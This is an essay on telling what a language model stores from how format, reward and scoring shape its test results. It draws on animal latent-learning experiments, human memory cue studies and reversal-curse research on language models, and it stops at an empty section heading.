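# Separating what an AI model stores from the effects of format, reward and test design in retrieval evaluations

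## What can a wrong answer on a retrieval test mean?

A retrieval evaluation tests whether a language model can produce a particular piece of information, such as the home town of a singer, the boiling point of a compound, or one clause in a long contract. Researchers read the scores as evidence of what a model has learned, and developers use them to decide what to train next. Both uses depend on knowing why the wrong answers were wrong. The model may lack the information, have it but fail to use it, or give the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects. Some right answers are also just lucky guesses. Psychologists who studied memory in animals and people faced the same problem long before language models existed, and several of their methods can be applied to these evaluations.

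A language model is a neural network, a program that passes text through layers of connected units and produces more text. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training algorithms adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and most of what a model has learned is stored in them. During pre-training, developers train the network to continue text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The weights do not change when people later put questions to the finished model.

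The model can draw on its weights and on its prompt, which is the text it receives along with the request. A closed-book question tests the weights alone, because the model has to answer without documents or search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such questions. Other tests put a document in the prompt and ask about its contents. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in several settings. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on closed-book questions, 62.1% on tasks with a supplied document and 73.2% when it could search the web. The three sets contain different questions, so the gaps between the scores do not measure how much the document or the search engine helped. But the gaps do show that no single score can be treated as the model's general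 grasp of facts.

### From storage to score

Storage means that the weights or the prompt contain information from which the model could recover the fact. Retrieval means applying that information to a particular question. It is also called recall when the model has to produce the answer itself. Recognition is the easier task of picking out or endorsing a correct answer that the test displays. Expression means giving the retrieved information as an answer that the scorer accepts.

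*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model could score zero on this question for several reasons. Its weights may not connect the band with the club. The connection may be there, but the model can state it only when a question starts from Oasis, not when it starts from the club. Or the model may mention Oasis in a paragraph on the Manchester music scene and get no credit because the scorer requires an exact match.

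Failures of expression can be common, even when a drop in score looks like forgetting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its exact-match score fell from 65.03 to 43.95. Among 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not, 77.3% of the failures were mismatches of format or length. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the lost answers. The medical training data paired each correct option with an explanation, so a habit of longer replies is a plausible cause. However, the 90.0% does not measure expression alone, because worked examples may also help a model find an answer, and some of the 300 replies were wrong in substance.

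The fault can also lie in the test. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of language-model evaluation in Korean, counted 5,808 responses as incorrect. Of these, 262 had a missing or invalid answer, and 342 came from questions with a wrong answer key, ambiguous options or a typing error. These 604 responses, about a tenth of the total, are not good evidence about what the models had stored.

### The accounting

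A small formula keeps the steps apart. Let *s* be the share of the tested facts that the model stores, *r* the share of those stored facts that it retrieves when the test asks for them, and *e* the share of the retrieved facts that it expresses acceptably. The share of facts that make it through the whole chain is

x = s · r · e

and the score, as a proportion of full marks, is

A = x + (1 − x)g

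where *g* is the chance of getting credit when the chain has failed somewhere. Because *r* counts only stored facts and *e* only retrieved ones, the multiplication is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent. Blind guessing among four options makes *g* equal to 0.25, so a model that stores nothing at all scores 25%. Questions that call for a name or a number bring *g* much closer to zero. Cheng and colleagues kept yes/no answers out of their closed-book set for this reason: a model can guess them.

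Three invented models each score 45% with *g* set to zero. The last three columns give the score each model would reach if a developer made one step perfect and left the other two unchanged.

| Model | s | r | e | Score | Perfect storage | Perfect retrieval | Perfect expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 45% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
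| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 45% | 50% | 50% | 81% |

Model B needs more information, which in practice means a larger model or broader pre-training data. The same expensive work on Model A would gain at most five points. Calderon and colleagues recommend post-training for a model like A because it often improves the use of facts a model already stores. They report that leading models store nearly all the facts in their test but fail to recall many of them. Model C needs clearer instructions about the answer's format or a more tolerant scorer, and few if any new facts.

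An evaluator cannot tell from the 45% which of the three models is being tested. The score gives one equation with four unknowns, so the evaluator has to run a second test that changes something, and the choice of what to change determines what the comparison can reveal. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, giving the model each item twice, once unaided and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. It classes a failure unaided followed by a success with the rule as a "recall failure". But supplying the rule can correct the answer whether the model never stored the rule or stored it and failed to retrieve it, so the comparison cannot separate *s* from *r*. According to the paper, such a result leaves open whether the model held an older version of the rule or none. The comparison does isolate problems that arise after retrieval, because a model that is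 still wrong with the rule in the prompt has a problem that storing more policy would not fix.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists found a better second test in the 1960s. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They wanted to know how much ordinary forgetting is a failure of access.

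Their data came from 929 high-school pupils in and around Toronto. Each pupil heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words to remember, grouped under category names that were also read out. The name "weapons", for example, came before "bomb" and "cannon". Half of each class then received a booklet with the category names printed in it, and the other half received a booklet of blank numbered lines. Nobody had told the pupils which kind of test was coming. The two halves had therefore heard and stored the same material in the same way when the test began, so any difference in their results had to arise during recall.

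Pupils given the category names recalled more words on all nine versions of the list, though on one of the shortest versions the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap was largest on the list of 48 words with one word per category, where pupils recalled roughly 35 words with the category names and 16 without, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%.

A pupil who reads "weapons" may guess "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this on the list with the smallest reliable gap in recall between pupils with and without cues. Pupils with cues wrote 3.1 more words on that list. In earlier surveys, people given a category name produced the average word on the list about 5% of the time, so guessing should have added about 0.16 correct words. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words. A cue experiment proves little without such a check on *g*.

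They also expressed the score as a product, much as the formula above does, by multiplying the number of categories from which a pupil recalled anything by the number of words recalled from each of those categories. The cues raised the number of categories. Across the lists that had more than one word in a category, words recalled per category averaged 2.32 with or without cues. So the category names helped pupils reach a group of words but had no measurable effect on how many words they recalled from it.

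Pupils can also be tested by showing them the words and asking which ones they had heard. Tulving and Pearlstone thought such recognition tests were only partly relevant, because they present the whole word, and a memory trace too weak for recall may still be enough for recognition. Similarly, a language model that chooses correctly among four options but cannot answer the open question may have stored the answer only weakly.

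The cue experiment shows that the words that came back with a cue had been available all along. It doesn't show whether the dozen or so words that the cued pupils still missed on the longest list had vanished or needed a better cue. Koriat (2000) gives an everyday example in which we can't recall an acquaintance's name now, but we recall it later or pick it out from among other names.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines accessibility for language models in a similar way. It counts a fact as accessible if at least one rewording of the question, without added hints, brings a correct answer. For facts that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others, the median share of correct replies over 30 wordings was 0.17 for a Gemma model and 0.13 for a Llama model. The definition catches information that a single question would miss, but it can also count lucky guesses.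 If a model with no relevant information had a 2% chance of guessing the answer on each try, and the tries were independent, it would succeed at least once in 30 tries about 45% of the time. Lucky guesses would be more likely for short answers from a small set, such as months or colours.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists draw a broader distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, which suggests that poor control of their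 hands had been hiding what they expected. Removing the obstacle does not always reveal competence. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence in terms that do not depend on the contested question of whether a language model can be said to know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper illustrates the difference with one student who passes by cheating without knowing the subject and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

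Evaluators can credit a language model with information it lacks, because it guessed correctly or the question gave away the answer. They can also conclude that a model lacks information it has, because the wording, answer format or scorer hid it. Millière and Rathkopf criticize researchers for guarding almost exclusively against the first error. One of their examples is a study in which people judged deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

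The weak spot in the definition is the phrase "ideal conditions". An evaluator who keeps improving the conditions will eventually include the answer in them. If a hint would let any competent reader guess the fact, a correct answer after that hint is not evidence that the fact was stored. This is why Tulving and Pearlstone's calculations about guessing are useful, and why it helps to give the same hint to a subject that never encountered the information.

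### Where reward comes in

Reward can affect a retrieval score at three points, and arguments about what a model "really" learned often run them together.

A reward can be present while the learner meets the information, as when a rat finds food at the end of a maze it is exploring. Rats can also learn a maze without food and show what they have learned only when food appears, which psychologists call latent learning. In pre-training, a model gets nothing quite like the food. The same procedure adjusts its weights after each passage, whether or not anyone will ever ask about the contents.

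Developers can also reward a model's responses in later training. This reinforcement changes the model's weights, and so how likely it is to give those responses again. Rewarding short answers, or rewarding the model for declining when it is unsure, may therefore change the model's score on facts it stored months earlier.

The last factor is the scoring rule, which sets the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. On Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the time. It was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, but its accuracy over the whole set was 16.0%. Plain accuracy gives no points for either a blank or an error, so guessing is the best policy, and a cautious model appears to know little. It is unknown how many of the declined questions GPT-5 mini could have answered.

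An evaluator may write in the prompt that a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one. This works as an instruction, like a request to answer in French. It may well change the replies in that conversation, but neither promising points nor awarding them changes the weights unless a developer later trains the model on the results. A rat, by contrast, learns from the food it gets at the end of a test run, before the next run starts.

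## How did animal researchers separate learning from reward?

In an ordinary maze experiment, a hungry rat runs from a starting box to food in a goal box, and over the following days it enters fewer blind alleys. The food may cause the learning by strengthening the turns the rat has just made, as many psychologists of the 1920s believed. Or the rat may learn the maze by walking through it, and the food gives it a reason to take the short route. When every run ends with food, both explanations fit the drop in errors equally well, so experimenters began to vary when they provided food.

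### Moving the food

For *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* (1929), Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box from the first day, a second from the seventh day, and a third from the third day. On days when the goal box was empty, the second and third groups ate later, away from the maze. Their errors hardly fell during those days, then fell steeply after their first meal in the goal box. Blodgett called this latent learning.

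Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated Blodgett's experiment in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), using a longer maze with 14 choice points. They added a control group of hungry rats that never found food in the maze. A second group always found food, and a third found it only from day 11. By the start of the twelfth run, the late-fed rats had eaten in the maze once and the always-fed rats eleven times. Yet the two groups did equally well that day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data.

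The sudden drop in errors is evidence that the late-fed rats had been learning before day 11. A rat finds the food only after it has finished its run, so the meal on day 11 could not affect the rat's choices until day 12. The always-fed rats were new to the maze when their meals began, and their errors fell gradually over many days. If the late-fed rats had learned nothing before day 11, their errors should have fallen just as slowly. Instead, they improved overnight, and they are unlikely to have learned the whole route from a single meal. The number of runs cannot explain the change either, because the never-fed rats had made just as many and had improved only a little.

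Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots running times for the same three groups, but errors are better evidence of what the rats learned. A rat that expects food may run faster without knowing the maze any better, but running faster won't keep it out of blind alleys.

Performance can also get worse without any loss of learning. Ormrod (2008) describes an experiment by Elliott in which rats ran a maze faster for bran mash, a favourite food, than other rats did for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day Elliott kept the maze the same but switched the bran mash group to seeds, which gave the rats less reason to run it well, and their performance deteriorated.

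Two details complicate the Tolman and Honzik result. The never-fed rats improved slightly, so something other than food was changing their behaviour. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* also points out that the late-fed rats seemed to make fewer errors than the always-fed ones on the last seven days. The late-fed rats may have seen more of the maze in the same number of runs, because they had spent ten days wandering into blind alleys. Or the unexpected meal may have made them more eager than rats that had always been fed. The error curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

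### Learning with nothing to gain

In *Sensory Pre-Conditioning* (1939), Wilfred Brogden used neither a maze nor a goal. He presented a light and a sound together 200 times to eight dogs, with no food or shock. He then used shocks to train the dogs to lift a paw at one of the two signals. They also lifted the paw at the other signal, which he had never paired with shock. A dog that has recently been shocked may flinch at any light or noise, so Brogden also tested dogs that had received the shock training without the earlier pairings. These dogs hardly responded. The first group had evidently learned that the light and the sound went together before either signal was paired with shock.

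The dogs experienced both signals directly, but in other experiments the animal only watches. In *Discrimination Learning Without Reward*, Gazzaniga (1973) had one half of a monkey's brain watch while the other half performed the task. Surgery had cut the main connections between the hemispheres of his three rhesus monkeys, as well as the crossing of the optic nerves, so each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. Coloured filters let him show each eye a different pair of patterns at the same place on a panel.

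He first taught each hemisphere its own discrimination, with drops of water as the reward. Then he rewarded only every other trial. An earlier experiment had failed because withholding the water disrupted the monkeys' behaviour, but they kept working under this schedule. On rewarded trials, both hemispheres saw problems they already knew. On unrewarded trials, one hemisphere saw its familiar problem while the other saw a new pair of patterns, a swastika and a plus sign. The trained hemisphere controlled the choice, so the naive hemisphere repeatedly saw a hand press the panel with the same new pattern without any water being given.

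After each session of 40 such trials, Gazzaniga tested the naive hemisphere alone on the new patterns, still without water. All three monkeys eventually chose correctly on at least 8 trials out of 10. One needed 120 observation trials and another 200. The criterion is lenient, because a monkey choosing at random would pass 5% to 6% of the time on each test, and Gazzaniga repeated the test daily until he saw evidence of learning. Over five sessions, a guessing monkey would pass at least once about a quarter of the time. But three guessing monkeys would all pass within five sessions less than 2% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole result.

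The experiment had other weaknesses. In two of the monkeys, about 2 mm of fibres still joined the hemispheres at the front. Gazzaniga also could not rule out that frustration at missing the water had reached the watching hemisphere and affected its learning.

Intact animals can learn by watching too. In *Fish Can Infer Social Rank by Observation Alone* (2007), Grosenick, Clement and Fernald let male cichlid fish watch staged fights among five rivals, in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E. The bystanders neither fought nor ate while they watched. The researchers arranged who won, so a bystander could not simply rely on a rival's natural strength. When placed between B and D, which it had never seen fight each other, a bystander spent more time near D, the lower-ranked of the two. It could not have chosen by counting victories, as it could with A and E, because B and D had each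 won one fight and lost one.

In *Observational Spatial Memory in Clark's Nutcrackers and Mexican Jays* (1996), Bednekoff and Balda tested birds that live partly on buried seeds. Birds that had watched another bird hide seeds later found them more often than chance would predict. Chance is a weak baseline, however, if birds of a species tend to favour the same hiding places, because an observer could then find the seeds without remembering anything. A better comparison is with birds that search the same ground without having watched.

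Heyes, Jaldow and Dawson (1993), in *Observational extinction*, controlled more tightly what the observer saw. They trained each of 24 rats to push a joystick in one direction, left or right, for food. Eight then watched another rat make 50 unrewarded pushes in the direction they had been trained to push, and eight watched 50 unrewarded pushes in the opposite direction. The other eight spent ten minutes beside a rat in a compartment with no joystick. Each of the 24 then had the joystick to itself, with no food for pushing it either way, until it had gone five minutes without a push.

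An apparatus fault and the exclusion of one poorly trained animal left data from 21 rats. Rats that had watched unrewarded pushes in their own direction gave up soonest. Those that had watched pushes in the opposite direction made more of the previously rewarded pushes, and those that had watched no pushing made the most. The comparison between the first two groups is the most informative. Both had seen a rat, a joystick and 50 pushes without food, so a general effect of company or boredom would have affected both. Only the direction of the pushes differed, so the observers must have learned something about it.

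### Keeping the test from teaching

If a test rewards an animal with food for correct choices, the animal can learn the answer while being tested on whether it already knows it. Unrewarded test trials prevent this. The naive hemisphere in Gazzaniga's experiment received no water for correct choices, so it could not have learned the answer from rewards in the probe trials. The nutcrackers would find food whenever they searched in the right place, so their first searches are more informative than later ones.

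Animals respond less when their responses stop being rewarded, a process called extinction. Gazzaniga noted that his unrewarded probe trials would have worked against any weak learning in the early sessions. A monkey that stops responding may have learned the patterns but lost interest in the water tube. Success on unrewarded trials is therefore persuasive evidence of learning, but failure is ambiguous, and becomes more so the longer the test goes on.

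An experimenter can also keep an animal working by rewarding every choice. Heyes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heyes and Dawson in which rats watched others push the joystick left or right, then earned food for pushing it in either direction. The food could not teach them which way the other rats had pushed, yet rats that had watched leftward pushes made a larger share of their own pushes to the left. Another option is to score only the first few responses. In an experiment by Galef and colleagues, budgerigars that had watched another bird open a food cup with its foot were more likely to use a foot themselves, but only on the first two trials, so an average over a long session would have hidden the effect.

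### Does reward help when the information is the same?

These experiments leave open whether a reward helps animals remember, which is hard to test because rewards usually carry information as well. *Retention of information by object discrimination learning set experienced northern bluejays* (Lougee, 1971) used a procedure that gave the birds the same information with or without a reward. On the first trial of each problem, a blue jay chose between two objects, each covering a small well. Either both wells held half a mealworm or both were empty. If the jay found food, the object it had chosen was correct for the rest of the problem, and if it found nothing, the other object was. An experienced bird could therefore work out the correct choice for the next trial from either outcome.

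The five jays did better after a rewarded first trial. When Lougee left a gap of two, four or eight minutes between the second and third trials, the jays forgot a good deal whether or not the first trial had been rewarded, but they still did better on problems where it had been. With no gap between those two trials, scores on the third trial were almost identical.

Birds could do better after a rewarded first trial even if food did not strengthen the memory. A bird may choose an object on the first trial because it likes the colour or shape, and if it later forgets what happened, it will probably choose the same object again. That choice is correct only if the first trial was rewarded. Bessemer had proposed this explanation in 1966 for a similar difference in rhesus monkeys, and his figures, which Lougee reports, allow a rough check.

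Suppose a monkey remembers the outcome on a share *m* of the problems and gets those right. On the rest, it returns to its first choice with probability *p*. Its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p* after a rewarded first trial and *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) after an unrewarded one. The last two columns below are calculated from these formulas and the approximate scores.

| Delay | Score after a rewarded first trial | Score after an unrewarded first trial | Implied memory, *m* | Implied preference, *p* |
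|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 85% | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| 24 hours | 78% | 53% | 31% | 68% |

On this reading, memory fades while the monkey's object preferences stay about the same. The formulas don't require *p* to be so steady, so its steadiness supports Bessemer's explanation. Under this explanation, reward changes the chance of being right without remembering, which is the term *g* in the previous section's accounting formula, and memory can be equally good in both cases. Alternatively, monkeys might remember rewarded problems better and guess evenly when they forget. They would then have to remember 56% of the rewarded problems after a day and only 6% of the others.

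Lougee showed the jays a single, randomly chosen object on the first trial so that their preferences could not be correlated with reward. The jays did better after an *unrewarded* first trial, the opposite of what would be expected if reward strengthened memory. Lougee's explanation was that they tended to switch to whichever object was new on the second trial, which was correct when the first object was unrewarded. This tendency was strong enough to hide any effect of reward on memory. But it doesn't explain everything, because the reversed difference was still present after 24 hours, when the birds' overall score on the first trial after the delay was exactly 50%.

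Past rewards can affect animals in ways that a test of current performance does not detect. Wagner and Thomas, in *Reward magnitude shifts*, trained two groups of rats to run down an alley, one for large amounts of food and the other for small amounts. They then gave both groups small amounts until the two groups ran equally well. When they raised the reward for both, the rats that had once received large amounts adjusted faster.

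Gazzaniga suggested that reward may alert an animal that something worth storing is happening. If so, reward can affect what the animal stores without being necessary for storage.

### Hidden rewards and failed replications

Tolman and Honzik gave one group of rats no food in the maze, but getting out at the end of each run may itself have been a reward. The Animal Welfare Institute summarises an experiment in which one group of rats could go straight from the end of a maze to their home cage. They learned the maze about as well as hungry rats that found food at the end. Rats that an experimenter lifted out of the goal box learned significantly less well, possibly because they disliked being handled. So the way a rat leaves the maze affects how well it learns, and a run can be rewarding even when the goal box is empty.

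Escape from the maze could explain how the late-fed rats learned during the first ten days, but not why their errors fell so suddenly after day 11. The never-fed rats could also escape, and their errors showed no such fall. The experiment therefore separates what the rats had learned from what they did when they could get food, even if some reward other than food had helped them learn.

In 1949 John Seward weakened the objection further. He let rats explore a T-shaped maze with one white arm and one black arm for 30 minutes. The maze contained no food, and he did not lift the rats out as soon as they reached the end of an arm. When he later put food in one arm, they learned to go there faster than rats that had not explored. A critic can still reply that exploring is its own reward, but if every experience counts as rewarding, no experiment could disprove the claim that learning requires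 reward.

Another objection is that rats get bored. A rat may avoid a blind alley it has entered several times because the alley is no longer new, and this would look like knowledge of the route. Leckart found that boredom, or something like it, can outweigh a food reward. He forced rats into one arm of a T-shaped maze, where they found food, on 2, 6, 12 or 20 daily trials, while a fifth group had no forced trials. He then let all 60 rats choose freely, with the food still in the same arm. The groups with 6, 12 and 20 forced trials preferred the other arm. If an experimenter had treated these choices as a record of where the rats remembered finding food, they would have concluded that more training had taught the rats less. Boredom may well account for the slight improvement in the never-fed rats. It is a weaker explanation of the late-fed rats' sudden improvement, because their boredom had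 not increased overnight any more than that of the never-fed rats.

Results also varied across laboratories and designs, as Thistlethwaite reported in *A Critical Review of Latent Learning and Related Experiments* (1951). Spence and Lippitt, for example, failed to find latent learning when they ran thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water in one arm and food in the other. When the rats were later hungry and no longer thirsty, they kept going to the water side. This counts against the view that rats learn whatever they pass, but it doesn't show that they can learn only what earns a reward. The thirsty rats may have paid little attention to the food, or they may have noticed it and later kept to their habit. The experiment exposed the rats to the food's location but didn't establish whether they learned it.

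Later writers often claimed too much for the positive results. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found persistent errors. These included the claims that latent learning proves reinforcement unnecessary, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that Tolman's "cognitive map", a mental layout of the maze, was the only explanation. Jensen has a point about behavioural theories. Clark Hull, one of the most influential behaviourists, allowed in his later theory that the size of a reward affects performance without changing the strength of the habit, which accounts for much of what Tolman and Honzik found. The rats may have stored a map or a chain of habits, but on either view they had stored more by day 11 than they had shown.

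### When a whole species fails

The same ambiguity arises when researchers compare species. If rats solve a problem and fish do not, the fish may lack the ability, or they may be less hungry, see the signals poorly, or have trouble making the required movement. Researchers do not know how to make the two species equally hungry.

In *Phyletic Differences in Learning* (1965), M. E. Bitterman proposed addressing this with a method he called control by systematic variation. His example was a task in which the experimenter repeatedly swaps the correct and incorrect choices. Rats adjust faster with each swap, while the fish in his early experiments did not improve. He reasoned that if the fish failed because they were not hungry enough, there should be some level of hunger at which they improve. An experimenter can therefore vary hunger widely between groups of fish and see whether any group improves.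 If none does, hunger is an unlikely explanation, and the experimenter can test the size of the reward, the signals or the time between trials the same way.

The method is laborious and has no definite end, because an untried set of conditions may be the one that works. Bitterman and two colleagues reported in 1973 that goldfish improved over repeated swaps under suitable training conditions. The earlier failures were real but depended on how the experimenters trained the fish.

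In *Vertebrate Intelligence: The Null Hypothesis* (1985), Euan Macphail argued that researchers must exclude differences in perception, movement and motivation before saying that a species lacks an intellectual ability. He thought that they had not done so for any claimed difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, and that the sensible default was to assume there was none. Critics objected that this standard is almost impossible to meet, since someone can always suggest another untested condition. The objection is fair if Macphail's default is treated as a finding that all these species are equally intelligent. The default is easier to defend as a rule about evidence, because a single well-controlled success shows that an ability exists, while a failure shows only that the animal did not succeed under the conditions tried.

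### Four rules for a fair test

An experimenter who wants to know what an animal has learned, apart from what reward made it do, should follow four rules.

1. Give every group the same information and vary only the reward. Counting trials is not enough, because unfed rats may explore more of a maze than fed ones on the same number of runs. The experimenter has to control, or at least record, what each animal meets.

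2. Make a correct response worth the same to every group at the test. This means equal hunger and equal food. Since earlier rewards can leave lasting effects, it also helps to check that the groups work equally hard for that food on some other task they all know.

3. Give no feedback that could teach the answer until the response has been scored. The experimenter can reward nothing, reward every choice, or count only the first response. An unrewarded test should be short, and should include a few familiar problems, so that an animal that has stopped trying does not pass for one that has learned nothing.

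4. Test a group that never had the exposure but had the same handling, hunger and food. In one maze experiment with 21 rats, some explored the test maze for six hours over two days while the controls stayed in a different maze, and the explorers then did better once food appeared. Had the controls done equally well, the explorers' success would have been no evidence that they had learned anything from exploring.

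## Do language models keep information they were not trained to use?

Pre-training has no equivalent of Tolman and Honzik's maze runs without food. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that token more probable after the text before it.

Training on a fact does not train every use of it. Training a model on "Plato taught Aristotle" adjusts its prediction of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but does not train it to produce "Plato" when "Aristotle" comes first. The nearest equivalent to the animal design is therefore to present a fact in one form, or as part of one task, and test it in another.

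### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The training data also included a third group of facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

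| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The scorer required an exact match, which is harder with a description than with a name. That partly explains the gap between 50.0% and 96.7%, but not the 0.0%, because the reversed questions in that row asked for names.

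Training can make the right answer more probable without making the model produce it, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of another name from the fine-tuning data. Both names had appeared in training, so familiarity alone would not favour the correct one. The researchers found no reliable difference in 12 comparisons, which covered three training runs at each of four model sizes. The correct name was slightly less probable on average in 11 of the 12, so the results do not suggest a small benefit that the tests were too weak to detect.

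The researchers also looked for the same pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother or father 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten tries. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know which orders GPT-4's training text contained. They also kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered the first question, so some drop was likely on the second. But Llama base models, which were not used to choose the pairs, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The 33% is for a 2023 model and does not indicate how current models would score.

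### Memorised but out of reach

Changes other than reversing a fact can also make a model fail. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on these alone. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models what the questions meant and how to answer them, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain their failures.

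With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, a model could predict the start of each fact in its training text with over 99% accuracy. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Varying the text solved the problem, but using a larger model and making as many as 1,350 passes through the biographies did not.

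| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a model trained on sentences in a fixed order can predict the employer from the sentences before it. It learns, in effect, that the person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. When the order and wording vary, the name is the most reliable cue, so the model connects each fact to the name.

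The model that scored 9.7% had stored the facts, since it produced them when given the right opening text. Fine-tuning could not fix its retrieval, so a diagnosis of poor retrieval does not guarantee that post-training will help. The timing of the questions made a large difference. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), compares this to studying past exam papers, because the model first learns facts from the questions and only later connects them with the biographies.

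### A definition that covers both failures

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider weakness. In their setup, a model trains on the sequence [*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)], where *x* is an input such as a document, *t* is a task cue such as a question about it, and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the correct output. Another task, *t*′, could also apply to *x*, and the model has learned to do *t*′ from other examples. The model shows latent learning if it can later give *f*(*x*, *t*′) without *x* in its context. The researchers claim that training the weights on *t* does not in general prepare a model for *t*′.

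Suppose *x* is "Plato taught Aristotle". The definition leads to four tests, with these predicted results:

| Question | With *x* in the prompt | Without *x* in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (*t*) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (*t*′) | Correct | Wrong |

The researchers built four benchmarks around this pattern and trained models from scratch on each. The first uses 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. For example, if dax are fiercer than fep, then fep are meeker than dax. The training data included 20,000 forward statements and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The models recalled the other 200 facts in the forward direction and could reverse a fact placed in the prompt, but scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Because the models had seen 99% of the reversals, this result counters the objection that the models in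 Berglund and colleagues' experiment had seen too few reversed pairs to learn the pattern.

The second benchmark replaces facts with codes. Each of its 4,096 codebooks is a table that converts 40 input symbols into output symbols. The training data contained every table in full and many messages encoded with each one, but for some codebooks the messages never used certain symbols. In the test, the model received a codebook's identifier and a message containing only those symbols. The model could recite the table, including the entries it needed, and could encode the message when the table was in the prompt. When the table was not in the prompt, it again scored close to zero.

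A third benchmark uses simulated mazes, each containing 20 objects. During training, the agent had to find 15 of them and often passed the other five, much as a rat might pass food when it isn't hungry. In the test, the agent had to go to one of those five. Agents in one version trained by reinforcement learning on images of 3,072 mazes, while those in the other learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. The agents did worse on the five objects that had never been targets, though not as badly as the models in the text tasks, because an agent can come across an object by wandering. The agents in the image version also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not ignore the objects they didn't need.

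In the fourth benchmark, a model can appear to have learned latently when it has not. The benchmark describes 1,100 entities in a hierarchy of categories and uses multiple-choice questions with 64 options, so a blind guess is right 1.6% of the time. Ordinary models did fairly well on reversals when associations pointed to the answer. For example, a model that has never read that eagles have wings may still choose "wings" because it associates eagles with birds. Scores fell when the researchers took the wrong options from the same branch of the hierarchy, which made associations less helpful.

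### Giving the model the past episode

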